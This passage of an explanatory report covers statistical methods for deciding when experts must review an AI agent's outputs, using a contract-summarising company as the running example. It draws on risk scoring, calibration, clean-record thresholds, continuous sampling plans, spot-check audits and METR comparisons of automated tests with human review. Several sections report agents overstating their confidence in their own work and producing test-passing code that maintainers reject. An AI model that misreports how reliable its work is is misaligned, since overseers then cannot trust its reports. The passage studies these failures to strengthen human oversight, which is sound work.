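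The rule overstates the value of review if reviewers sometimes introduce errors into correct outputs. If f is the chance of this happening, and the new errors are equally serious, a check is worth making only when p × s × L − (1 − p) × f × L > c. At f = 0.1%, the company's threshold rises slightly, to 1.8%. At f = 1.2%, the lawyers would add as many errors as they remove, so the threshold rises to 3.6% and checking the average summary is no longer worthwhile.

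In other respects, the rule underestimates the value of review, because it leaves out what the company learns from a check and treats each error as a separate loss. If a software update makes the agent misread every contract in one format, the check that first reveals the problem may prevent a hundred errors.

### Estimating the risk of a single case

To apply the rule case by case, the company needs a p for each summary. The easiest of several ways to get one is to ask the agent how sure it is. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues found that the language models of the time mostly output confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. These numbers are too coarse for the contract company, which has to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

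Another method is to run the agent several times on the same contract and compare the results. If four runs out of five give a notice period of 90 days and one gives 30, a lawyer should look at that clause. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. The entropy is 0 if all five runs fall in one group. If four fall in one group and one in another, it is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or about 0.5. Five runs might cost the company a few dollars, far less than a lawyer's check. But the method finds only errors that vary from run to run, and the researchers don't claim that it detects answers that are consistently wrong.

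A company can also have a separate model estimate the risk, such as an AI judge that escalates doubtful summaries. Or it can estimate the risk from features of the case, such as the contract's length, the number of amendments, and whether the file is a scan. It would fit a statistical model to past reviews to find which features went with errors. This has the advantage of not relying on the agent's view of its own work.

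But the past reviews missed some errors. At a catch rate of 0.6, a true error rate of 2% appears in the lawyers' records as 1.2%, so a model fitted to those records will understate the risk. It will also learn to predict only the errors that lawyers notice. If lawyers nearly always overlook a liability cap hidden in an appendix, contracts with long appendices will look safe in the records. To avoid this, the company needs a smaller set of summaries that two or more lawyers have checked thoroughly.

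### From a score to a threshold

A score of 2% from one of these methods doesn't necessarily mean a 2% chance of an error. Scores are calibrated if they match the actual error rates, so that about 20 of every 1,000 summaries scored at 2% contain an error. Researchers often measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They sort the outputs into bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the actual error rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin.

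A low calibration error is easy to achieve when errors are rare. If 2% of contract summaries are wrong, a program that assigned every summary a risk of 0% would have a calibration error of only two percentage points. A program that assigned every summary a risk of 2% would be perfectly calibrated, but neither program would help decide which summaries to check. Routing also needs discrimination, which means that wrong outputs get higher risk scores than right ones.

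Calibration is easier to fix than discrimination. If summaries given a 1% chance of error are wrong 3% of the time, the company can read 1% as 3% from then on. The usual techniques fit a curve that maps scores to the error rates observed in a set of expert-checked outputs. The curve keeps the outputs in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. If the agent's wrong summaries get the same scores as its right ones, recalibration can't separate them.

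Once it has a usable ranking, the company has to choose a cut-off. Researchers in *selective prediction* study systems that answer some cases and decline to answer the rest, and they describe a cut-off by its coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles alone, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. A stricter cut-off lowers coverage and, if the score is any good, also lowers selective risk.

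Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to choose a cut-off with a guarantee in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Applied to the summaries, their procedure has four steps:

1. Experts check a random set of outputs that played no part in building the score.
2. For a candidate cut-off, the company counts the errors among the outputs that would go out unreviewed.
3. It calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, high enough to allow for bad luck in the sample and for having tried several cut-offs.
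4. It picks the cut-off with the highest coverage whose upper limit is still below the target.

On a standard image recognition test, a system handled almost 60% of the images with an error rate that was guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, to be at most 2%.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2022 paper of that name, offers a simpler calculation and a weaker promise. The company picks a quantity that can only fall as it routes more outputs to experts. Here, that is the share of all summaries that are both wrong and unreviewed. It also picks a ceiling for this share, α. From a set of n checked summaries, it counts the errors E that a given cut-off would leave unreviewed, then chooses the cut-off that routes the fewest summaries while satisfying

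(E + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator treats the next summary as an unreviewed error, the worst case. Suppose the company has 2,000 checked summaries, 40 of them wrong, and wants at most 6 unreviewed errors per 1,000 summaries. An E of 11 gives 12/2,001, just under 0.6%, while an E of 12 gives 0.65%, so the company must lower the cut-off until the routed pile contains 29 of the 40 known errors. With fewer than 166 checked summaries, even an E of zero fails the test, and the company has to route everything.

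Both guarantees assume that next week's contracts and the checked ones are like random draws from the same pile. Conformal risk control needs a form of this assumption that statisticians call exchangeability. A new model, a new set of instructions or a newly acquired subsidiary with unusual contracts can break the assumption, and the calculation doesn't detect this. Geifman and El-Yaniv's limit holds with high probability for the cut-off that the company picked. The conformal guarantee holds only on average, so the share of unreviewed errors may exceed α in some weeks and with some sets of checked summaries.

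The averages also cover all contracts, so the company could meet its target of 6 per 1,000 even if the rate were 2 per 1,000 in supply contracts and 40 per 1,000 in a small group of leases. If it cares about the rate for leases, it needs a separate set of checked leases.

The guarantees also depend on the accuracy of the experts' verdicts. If the lawyers caught 60% of the errors in every part of the checked set, and the calculated ceiling was 6 unreviewed errors per 1,000, the true ceiling would be about 10. Neither method counts the errors that lawyers miss in the outputs sent to them for review.

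### How well do agents judge their own work?

An agent has more chances to make a mistake than a model that answers a single question. An agent that gets each of 20 independent steps right 99% of the time completes the task without a mistake only 82% of the time. If its confidence estimate is based on how well the last few steps went, the estimate will be too high.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterwards, when the agent had more information, but the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work, instead of asking whether it was correct,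 gave the best calibration.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut reached a similar conclusion in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). All the models they tested were overconfident, and several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. Most models could still predict better than chance which tasks they would complete.

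An agent can be badly calibrated and still be more confident in the answers that are more likely to be correct. OpenAI's *BrowseComp* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. OpenAI's Deep Research agent answered about half of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 91%. Yet accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ran it many times on each question and kept the answer it was most confident in. A company could recalibrate such a confidence score against expert-checked outputs and then use it.

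Better estimates may come from looking at the agent's whole run. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), Zhang, Xiong and Wu fitted a simple model to features of the run, such as how the agent's confidence changed from step to step. They report better calibration and discrimination than existing methods on eight benchmarks. For the contract company, signs of trouble might include the agent opening three versions of the same contract or searching repeatedly for a clause.

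All of these tests predate the strongest agents of late 2026, which may judge their own work better. The tests also used tasks that agents often failed. At the contract company, 98% of summaries are fine, and nobody has shown that an agent can reliably pick out the 2% of its own summaries that aren't. A company that wants to rely on an agent's confidence has to test it on the company's own cases.

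### What routing saves

Suppose the contract company has a good risk score, and the riskiest 20% of summaries contain 70% of the errors. The lawyers check those 200 summaries, which contain 14 of the week's 20 errors, and catch 60% of the 14, or 8.4. That leaves 11.6 of the 20 errors uncaught. If the lawyers checked a random 20% instead, those summaries would contain only 4 errors, and the lawyers would catch 2.4.

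| What the lawyers check | Errors that escape | Cost of checks | Loss from escaped errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 20 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| a random 20% | 17.6 | $10,000 | $88,000 | $98,000 |
| the riskiest 20% | 11.6 | $10,000 | $58,000 | $68,000 |
| everything | 8 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 |

Routing is the cheapest policy here, but it lets more errors through than full review. The 800 unreviewed summaries have an error rate of 0.75%, well below the threshold of 1.7%. Checking them would cost $40,000 and catch 3.6 more errors, or about $11,100 per error caught. If a serious error cost the company more than that, full review would be cheaper overall.

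The result depends on the quality of the score, but at these prices, routing costs less than full review as long as the riskiest 20% contain more than a third of the errors. The 70% is an assumption. Breast-screening programmes have tested routing by AI risk score on real patients, but a contract company can't use their figures.

Routing may also improve the review. Of the routed summaries, 7% contain an error, compared with 2% overall, so the prevalence effect should be weaker. The lawyers also have 50 hours of checking a week instead of 250, so they could spend longer on each summary. If they spent 30 minutes on each and caught 86% of the errors in the routed summaries, about 8 errors would escape overall, the same as with full review, for $20,000 instead of $50,000. No experiment has shown that they would catch that many.

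The opposite risk is that lawyers who know a program has sorted the summaries may relax about any it places near the cut-off. Showing them the score gives them one more thing to anchor on. The company can avoid this by presenting the routed summaries in random order without their scores.

### Errors that nobody routes

The main objection to routing is that the agent may make its worst errors with high confidence. For example, an agent that summarises a superseded draft of a contract may report high confidence, and five repeated runs may agree because they all open the same file. If the contract is also short and simple, every signal marks the summary as not needing review. Having the agent stop and ask when its confidence is low won't catch this error either.

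Routing can also hide its own failures. If lawyers check only the high-scoring summaries, a model retrained on their corrections learns only about those summaries. The score will also seem to predict errors correctly, because nobody has looked for errors in the other summaries.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the unreviewed outputs, as lawyers already do with documents in large lawsuits. Each side has to hand over the relevant documents and may have millions to search. Software ranks them by likely relevance, and lawyers stop reading at some point in the ranking. They then read a random sample of the rest to check what they missed. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the share among all the unread documents, which is called the *elusion* rate, and the procedure is called an elusion test.

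A low elusion rate can be misleading on its own. If the contract company's unreviewed pile has an error rate of 0.75%, it still holds 30% of all the errors because it is so large. The company should therefore multiply the rate by the size of the pile, which gives 6 errors a week, and compare that with the estimated 14 in the routed pile. It should also compare the rate with the overall error rate of 2%. If the rates are equal, the score is no better than random choice.

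If the lawyers audit 50 unreviewed summaries a week, they check 650 over 13 weeks. These contain about 5 errors if routing works as assumed, and 13 if the score is worthless. If the lawyers catch 60% of errors, they would find about 3 in the first case and about 8 in the second. Thirteen weeks is thus enough to notice a complete failure of the score, although chance could blur the difference. A partial failure would take longer to detect.

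Because an audit is a measurement, the lawyers should do it more carefully than a routine check. A federal court in Illinois described a demanding audit in its 2018 order on document searches in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. When a party used software to exclude documents, the validation sample combined 2,000 excluded documents with 500 that reviewers had marked relevant and 500 they had marked irrelevant. An expert then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. This tests the reviewers as well as the software, and keeps earlier decisions from influencing the expert.

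The contract company could do the same by mixing unreviewed summaries with some that a lawyer had approved and some that a lawyer had corrected. It could also sample large contracts at a higher rate, say one in five instead of one in sixteen, as long as it picks contracts at random within each group and weights the results to account for the different rates. The verdicts on low-scoring summaries would give it the data to retrain the score.

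If the company audits 50 of 800 unreviewed summaries, it has a 1 in 16 chance of catching a particular confident error, and by then somebody may have acted on it. Auditing protects the company against a type of error that recurs, since an example will eventually land in the sample, but not against a single disastrous error. A low risk score is therefore a poor reason to skip an expert's check on an action the company can't reverse.

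## How long a record of good work justifies checking less?

A risk score helps a company choose which outputs to check. A company may also want to check fewer outputs overall because the agent has done well so far. For example, the lawyers might consider reading fewer summaries after finding no errors in 100 in a row. Whether that is wise depends on how high the agent's error rate could be if it produced such a record by luck.

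### What a clean record shows

An agent with a true error rate of p produces n correct outputs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, as long as one error doesn't make another more likely. At p = 2%, the chance of 100 good summaries in a row is 13%, so a clean record of that length is only weak evidence against a 2% error rate. By convention, statisticians rule out an error rate if it would produce such a good record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

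(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about

p = 3 / n

This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had an operation go wrong, for records of more than 30 cases. If 100 checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3%. If 300 checks find none, it is 1%.

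For shorter records, the exact calculation is better. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use it to assess when an agent may stop asking for permission. They work for Pheo, which sells software for controlling agents. They criticise a rule they call common, which drops approval after ten clean runs. Ten clean runs can't exclude a failure rate of 25.9%.

That figure is a limit rather than a forecast. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the first run, the chance that the eleventh run fails is 1 in 12, or 8.3%. A company with good earlier evidence, such as results from a similar agent, could justify a lower figure, but the answer would then depend on how relevant that evidence is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback take this approach in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*.

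The rule of three also assumes that reviewers recognise every error. At a catch rate of s, a lawyer rejects a summary with probability s × p, so n clean checks show only that s × p is below 3 / n. The limit on the error rate itself is

p = 3 / (n × s)

| To show an error rate below | Clean checks at s = 1 | at s = 0.6 | at s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 100 | 200 |
| 2% | 150 | 250 | 500 |
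| 1% | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Showing an error rate below 1% therefore takes 300 clean checks with perfect reviewers and 500 with the lawyers' assumed catch rate. Utah set a threshold of 250 reviewed cases for an AI system that renews prescriptions. If all 250 were clean, they would show an error rate below 1.2% with perfect reviewers, or below 2% with the lawyers' catch rate. If the company estimated the catch rate s by planting 100 errors, its estimate of 60% could be ten points too high. It should then use 0.5, which raises the requirement from 500 clean checks to 600.

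Real records usually contain some errors, and each one found raises the number of checks needed. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one error found and 6.3 with two, so at s = 0.6, a company that finds one error needs about 790 checks to show an error rate below 1%. With a 2% error rate, the contract company's agent has about a 1 in 400 chance of getting through 500 checks without the lawyers finding an error.

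### How long the record has to be

The right length depends on what an error costs. A check stops being worth its cost once the error rate is below c / (s × L), where c is the cost of the check and L the loss from an error. The company can show that the rate is this low when 3 / (n × s) is below c / (s × L), which means

n > 3 × L / c

The number of clean checks the company needs doesn't depend on the lawyer's catch rate. A lawyer who misses more errors makes the record less convincing but also makes each further check less valuable, and the two effects cancel out. At $5,000 per error and $50 per check, the company needs 300 clean checks. If the agent sent termination notices and a wrong one cost $200,000, the company would need 12,000.

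These checks cost n × c, which is about 3 × L, or three times the loss from one serious error. A company that already checks everything gets this evidence as a by-product, but one that started without a gate would have to pay for it.

With a limit of 1%, an agent that passes this test could still make ten serious errors a week if it writes 1,000 summaries. Taneja and Weber similarly point out that, at a failure rate of 0.5%, an agent taking 1,000 unattended actions has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure.

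One vendor proposes different tolerances for different actions. An agent would need 29 clean approvals to edit documentation unattended (a 10% tolerance), 59 to run ordinary commands (5%), and 149 to change business logic (2%). Thirteen kinds of action, including deleting a repository and changing access rights, would always need a person. Nobody has tested whether these tolerances lead to acceptable losses.

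### Looking at the results as they arrive

The rule of three assumes that the company chose n before it started. In practice, managers look at the results every week and relax the checks when the results are good, which gives a poor agent many chances to pass by luck. Under Taneja and Weber's rule, a rejection resets the agent's count to zero and it tries again. An agent that fails exactly 2% of the time needs 965 approvals on average to complete a clean run of 149. Taneja and Weber present the 965 as the amount of checking their rule requires, but it also means that an agent at the 2% limit always passes eventually.

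Sequential tests allow repeated looks at the results. Abraham Wald published the best-known one in 1945. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) explains a modern version as a series of bets. The contract company, which expects the agent's true error rate to be 0.5%, could start with an imaginary dollar and bet against the claim that the rate is 2% or more.

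After each correct summary, the company multiplies its stake by 0.995 / 0.98, or about 1.015, because the better agent is slightly more likely to produce a correct summary. After each error, it multiplies the stake by 0.005 / 0.02, or 0.25. If the error rate is 2%, the bet is fair, since 0.98 × 1.0153 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the player continues or how often they look at the total. The company can therefore relax its checks when the stake reaches $20, because an agent with a 2% error rate has at most a 5% chance of ever getting that far.

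With perfect reviewers, this takes 198 clean checks in a row, compared with about 150 for a test with a fixed number of checks. The company needs the extra 50 or so to be able to look at the results at any time. An error sets the agent back by about 91 clean checks rather than to zero, and an agent with an error rate of 0.5% passes after about 370 checks on average. At s = 0.6, the lawyers would find errors in 1.2% of a bad agent's summaries and 0.3% of a good one's. The company then needs 331 clean checks in a row, and each error sets the agent back by 153.

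Zhou and colleagues use such bets for a harder problem, in which auditors choose each case based on what they have already found. They report reaching valid conclusions with as few as 20 observations. So few could plausibly be enough to show that an agent fails often on some kind of case, but 20 clean outputs aren't enough to show that its error rate is low, since an agent that fails 13% of the time could still produce them.

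*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after a change, uses Wald's test to check whether an agent that should pass 90% of its runs has fallen to 80%. It gives an average of 52 runs for the test if the agent still passes 90%, about half as many as a fixed-size test needs. It gives an average of 34 runs if the agent has fallen to 80%, but Wald's usual approximation gives about 54 for the same settings.

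Other recent methods add cheap AI judgements to the human checks. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proposes a sequential test that chooses, for each item, an AI score, a human label, or an AI score followed by a human check. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines AI judgements with human labels in a running estimate that stays valid however often it is checked. On a dataset of people's preferences between chatbots, this method needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. The saving is useful, but an interval that wide can't distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% one.

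A test may also be inconclusive. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers agents that propose changes to themselves. Its method keeps the old version whenever the evidence for the new one is inconclusive, and allows extra sampling only if the tester planned it in advance or uses a test that stays valid when samples are added. If the contract company's result were inconclusive, the lawyers would keep checking as before.

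### Dodge's plan: relax, but keep looking

A test gives a verdict at one moment, after which the agent may get worse. Harold Dodge published a rule for factory production lines in 1943 that never stops testing. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Labs, describes his plan, known as CSP-1, as a short algorithm:

1. Check every item until i items in a row are free of defects.
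2. From then on, check only a fraction f of the items.
3. On finding a defect, go back to step 1.

The company can work out in advance how much checking this involves. At an error rate of p, full checking lasts for (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p × (1 − p)^i) items on average before a clean run of i is complete. Sampling then lasts for 1 / (f × p) items on average before the next error turns up. Adding up the items checked in both phases and dividing by all the items gives the share inspected:

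F = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

If reviewers find and correct every error in the items they check, a share p × (1 − F) of all items will still contain errors.

If the contract company uses i = 100 and f = 0.1, and p = 2%, full checking lasts about 327 summaries and sampling lasts 500. The lawyers check 46% of all summaries, and about 1.1% of summaries go out with a serious error. These formulas describe long-run averages. In Mayureesawan's simulations, they were very accurate for CSP-1 runs of at least 2,000 items, which is two weeks' work for the contract company.

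When reviewers miss errors, more errors escape for two reasons. The lawyers let errors through in the summaries they read, and they also read fewer summaries, because an overlooked error counts towards the clean run. A careless team would therefore reach the sampling phase sooner than a careful one. If the lawyers catch a share s of the errors in the summaries they read, they find errors at a rate of s × p. This rate replaces p in the formula for F, and the escaped share becomes p × (1 − s × F). At s = 0.6, F falls to 27% and the escaped share rises to 1.7%.

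| Agent's error rate | Checked, s = 1 | Escaped, s = 1 | Checked, s = 0.6 | Escaped, s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12% | 0.18% | 11% | 0.19% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.1% | 27% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% | 70% | 2.9% |
| 10% | almost 100% | almost 0% | 98% | 4.1% |

With perfect reviewers, the escaped share never exceeds about 1.1%, because a worse agent triggers more checking. Engineers call such a ceiling the average outgoing quality limit, which ASTM (2021), a standards organisation, defines as the worst average over all possible incoming error rates. At s = 0.6, the plan has no useful ceiling, because 40% of the errors get past the lawyers even if they read everything.

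The plan also costs more than full review at the company's prices, about $97,300 a week compared with $90,000. The good risk score assumed earlier brings the cost down to $68,000. The plan sets how many summaries to check but not which ones, and at s = 0.6 a check on an average summary saves $60 and costs $50, so skipping one loses $10 on average. The plan makes more sense as a safeguard for the summaries that routing leaves unreviewed, where it would increase checking if errors became common.

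A single error can send the whole team back to full checking, which may seem excessive. ASTM also describes a variant, CSP-2, that returns to full checking only if two defects appear too close together in the sample. *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (Mikami, 1956) studies a plan that lowers the sampled fraction in several steps and raises it one step after a defect. Both changes save reviewers some work, but a real decline in quality lasts longer before full checking resumes.

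Dodge calculated his ceiling for a process in "statistical control", which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman) defines as a constant probability of a defect and independent items. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a ceiling without this assumption, but that ceiling can be much higher. Suppose the agent makes no errors during full checking and gets every summary wrong once sampling starts. On average, the lawyers find the first error in the tenth summary, after nine bad ones have gone out, so nine of every 110 summaries, or 8.2%, go out wrong. A milder version could easily happen if simple renewals arrived during full checking and a batch of leases followed.

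### Switching between levels of inspection

Factories that ship goods in batches use a related system. An inspector reads a random sample from each batch and rejects the batch if the sample contains too many defects. The international standard ISO 2859-1 adds rules for changing the strictness of inspection according to recent results, with normal, tightened and reduced levels. The American standard MIL-STD-105E is a close relative, and SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* gives its rules:

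| Current level | Change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | to reduced | 10 batches in a row pass |
| Normal | to tightened | 2 of 5 consecutive batches fail |
| Reduced | to normal | 1 batch fails |
| Tightened | to normal | 5 batches in a row pass |
| Tightened | stop inspection | 5 consecutive batches remain on tightened |

An agent would need ten good batches to qualify for less checking and could lose that status after one bad batch. The last row goes further than Dodge's plan, in which errors lead only to more checking. Under the switching rules, a supplier that can't get off tightened inspection must fix its process before anyone accepts more of its goods. For an agent, this would mean taking it out of service.

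Under these rules, an agent's chance of reaching reduced inspection depends heavily on the pass mark. The contract company could treat each day's 200 summaries as a batch, read 50 of them, and fail the batch if the lawyers find three or more errors. At s = 0.6, an agent with a 2% error rate has about an 80% chance of passing ten batches in a row and moving straight to reduced inspection, while an agent with a 5% error rate has about a 12% chance. If the lawyers failed a batch for a single error, the 2% agent's chance would drop to 0.2%.

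The items in a batch should also be produced under uniform conditions, according to the definition in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter. A day's work that mixes renewals, leases and supply contracts doesn't meet that definition, so the company would do better to form a separate batch for each type.

### Rules designed for AI systems

Dodge's plan treats all items alike, but an AI system can attach a confidence score to each output. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines these scores with random sampling. Experts check every output with a score below a threshold, plus a random fraction γ of the rest, and the threshold moves after each error they find. The aim is to keep the share of the system's errors that go unchecked close to a target, α.

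An error found in a random spot check raises the threshold a lot, because it represents many similar errors in outputs that nobody checked. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. With α = 20% and γ = 5%, one error found in a spot check moves the threshold as far as 75 errors found below it. Correct outputs don't move the threshold at all, so a long run of them can't lead to lighter checks, although it can under Dodge's plan.

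The guarantee doesn't require independent cases, a stable agent or calibrated scores, so it avoids most of the older plans' assumptions. However, it is loose until the agent has made many errors. The expected share of unaudited errors differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) / N, where η is the step size for the threshold and N is now the expected number of errors so far. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the numerator is 120. The contract company's agent makes about 1,040 errors a year, so after a year the guarantee would still allow the share to reach about 32% instead of 20%.

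Gibbs and colleagues recommend a different target when errors are rare: unaudited errors as a share of all outputs. With a year's 52,000 summaries, that share would be within about a quarter of a percentage point of its target. Their safety-screening experiments used two datasets with much higher error rates, 30% and 21%. On the second dataset, two of the three methods slightly exceeded the target.

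The method also assumes that the expert is always right. If the company kept the unaudited share at 20% but its lawyers caught only 60% of the errors in the work they checked, about 10 of the week's 20 errors would escape, 4 because nobody checked the work and 6 because the lawyers missed them.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose promoting an agent separately for each skill. The agent moves up a level when people correct its work less often than they did three review periods earlier, the correction rate is below a set limit, and a person authorises the change. It is demoted automatically if corrections become too frequent. An agent that has never needed a correction can't improve, so it never qualifies for promotion. Because a low correction rate can also come from careless review, Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors from time to time. Their small pilot tested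 ways to improve the agent's output but didn't test whether the promotion rule works.

In practice, organisations may keep requiring approval until they have a record of good work. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system of agents for scientific computing, lets agents read data and edit files in the user's own directories without approval, but a person must approve every job the agents submit. Before dropping approval for a class of actions, its developers want evidence that an agent can carry out those actions reliably without correction. They don't say how much evidence would be enough.

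### When a record doesn't apply to the next case

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out that the rule of three needs independent events with a constant probability, but agents' errors tend to cluster. If the company's 300 clean checks cover ten contracts from each of 30 templates, and the agent either understands a template or doesn't, the checks provide only 30 independent observations. The limit on the error rate would then be about 10% instead of 1%. The actual limit is usually somewhere between the two, so the company should record the template for each check and count how many different templates the lawyers have covered.

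The sample also has to represent the work. If the lawyers mostly read summaries with low confidence scores, the company has to weight the results to correct for this, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) recommends.

Reviewers also need to stay as good at catching errors as they were at the start, but people's attention fades during a long clean run. If the lawyers' catch rate fell steadily from 0.6 to 0.2 over the 500 clean checks, it would average 0.4, and the limit would be 1.5% instead of 1%. Planting errors throughout the run, instead of only at the start, would reveal the decline.

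Taneja and Weber also point out that the agent earns its record under supervision and then works without it. If a person kept steering the agent away from mistakes, the record partly reflects that person's work. This matters most for long tasks in which someone approves each step. The contract company can largely avoid this problem by judging the agent's first draft, before any lawyer has changed it, and counting every draft that needed a serious correction as an error.

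A change in the mix of work can raise the error rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent gets 0.2% of renewals and 10% of leases wrong. If leases make up 5% of contracts, the overall error rate is 0.7%. If the company buys a property business and leases rise to 25%, the overall rate is 2.7%. The company could not have predicted this increase from hundreds of correct renewals, so each type of task needs its own record.

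Separate records take longer to build. Ten types of contract that each need 500 clean checks require 5,000 in total, and a type that comes up 20 times a week takes 25 weeks to reach 500. More records also mean more chances to pass by luck. Taneja and Weber calculate that an operator with 100 separate records, each tested at the 5% level, should expect about five wrong promotions. The risk is real, though the figure of five assumes that all 100 agents or tasks sit right at the limit. A company with ten types could test each at 0.5%, which changes the 3 in the rule of three to 5.3 and raises the requirement for each type from 500 clean checks to about 880.

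Pooling similar types is quicker but assumes that the agent handles them equally well. Keeping them apart gives the company a separate, deliberately pessimistic limit for each type, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. The sum of ten upper limits would therefore overstate the company's likely number of errors.

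When an agent moves to a new model version, its record no longer justifies checking less, because the earlier checks were done on a different agent. The same applies to new instructions, tools or data sources that change how the agent works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates that state how independently an agent may act, and would require developers to renew them whenever the agent or its operating environment changes, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. In Dodge's plan, the equivalent is to go back to step 1.

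At 1,000 contracts a week, starting the record again would cause little delay, because the lawyers could collect another 500 checks in half a week. But if a type of contract needed 25 weeks and the company changed its model every four months, the agent would never complete a record for that type, and the lawyers would have to keep checking it. Staying on an older model would preserve the record, but the company would miss any improvements in the new one. A supplier may also change a model without announcing it, so the company needs a way to notice a later fall in quality.

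### Rare and expensive errors

Counting errors makes sense only if they cost roughly the same. Suppose one contract in 5,000 exposes the company to unlimited liability, the agent always leaves this out of its summary, and each omission costs $500,000. This fault adds only 0.02 percentage points to the error rate. But it comes up once every five weeks, so it costs an average of $100,000 a week, as much as the agent's 20 ordinary errors would cost without review.

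A record of 500 random checks has a 90% chance of containing no such contract. Even if one came up, the lawyer might miss the omission. To show that the agent gets fewer than 1% of these contracts wrong, the lawyers would need 500 clean checks of such contracts. Finding that many would take 2.5 million summaries, or 48 years.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) shows the same effect in programs that AI models wrote to simulate an environment. The examples used to write 60 of the programs didn't contain a rare situation, and the programs had no rule for it. When these programs were checked against separate acceptance samples, the 35 whose sample included the situation all failed, and the other 25 all passed.

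The company can search for rare cases instead of waiting for them. It could search its archive for contracts with unlimited liability and have the agent summarise 50 of them. If the agent always omits the clause, the first few summaries would show it. Fifty clean results would still allow an error rate of 10% at s = 0.6. Zhou and colleagues also warn that passing a targeted test doesn't show that an agent is generally robust, because the auditor may not have thought of the case that matters. Until it has better evidence, the company should send every contract with an unlimited-liability clause to a lawyer. It should find those contracts by searching the originals, because the agent's summaries leave the clause out.

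## Can automatic tests or an AI judge stand in for the expert?

An expert's verdict costs $50, so 500 clean checks on summaries of one type of contract cost the company $25,000, and it has to pay again after a change of model. A program could check the same summaries for less than $100. If its verdicts were as good as a lawyer's, the company could afford to check everything. Software companies have used automatic tests for decades, so programming offers the best evidence on how closely automatic verdicts match an expert's.

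### What tests in code miss

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared automatic tests with human review. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Human developers had already completed these tasks and written tests for them, which the agent couldn't see. The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests and found that none could be merged as they stood.

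Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, too few to estimate reliably how often passing code is unusable. One of the four didn't complete the task correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR estimated that a developer would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original developers took for a whole task.

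The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used reviewers with more authority. METR recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. They came from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with automatic tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes) by agents built on five models, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from an AI.

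METR also had the maintainers review 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

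Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code that ignored the project's conventions. They also rejected patches that broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem, even though the tests had passed. So the tests missed some of the errors they were meant to catch, as well as problems with code quality, which they weren't designed to measure.

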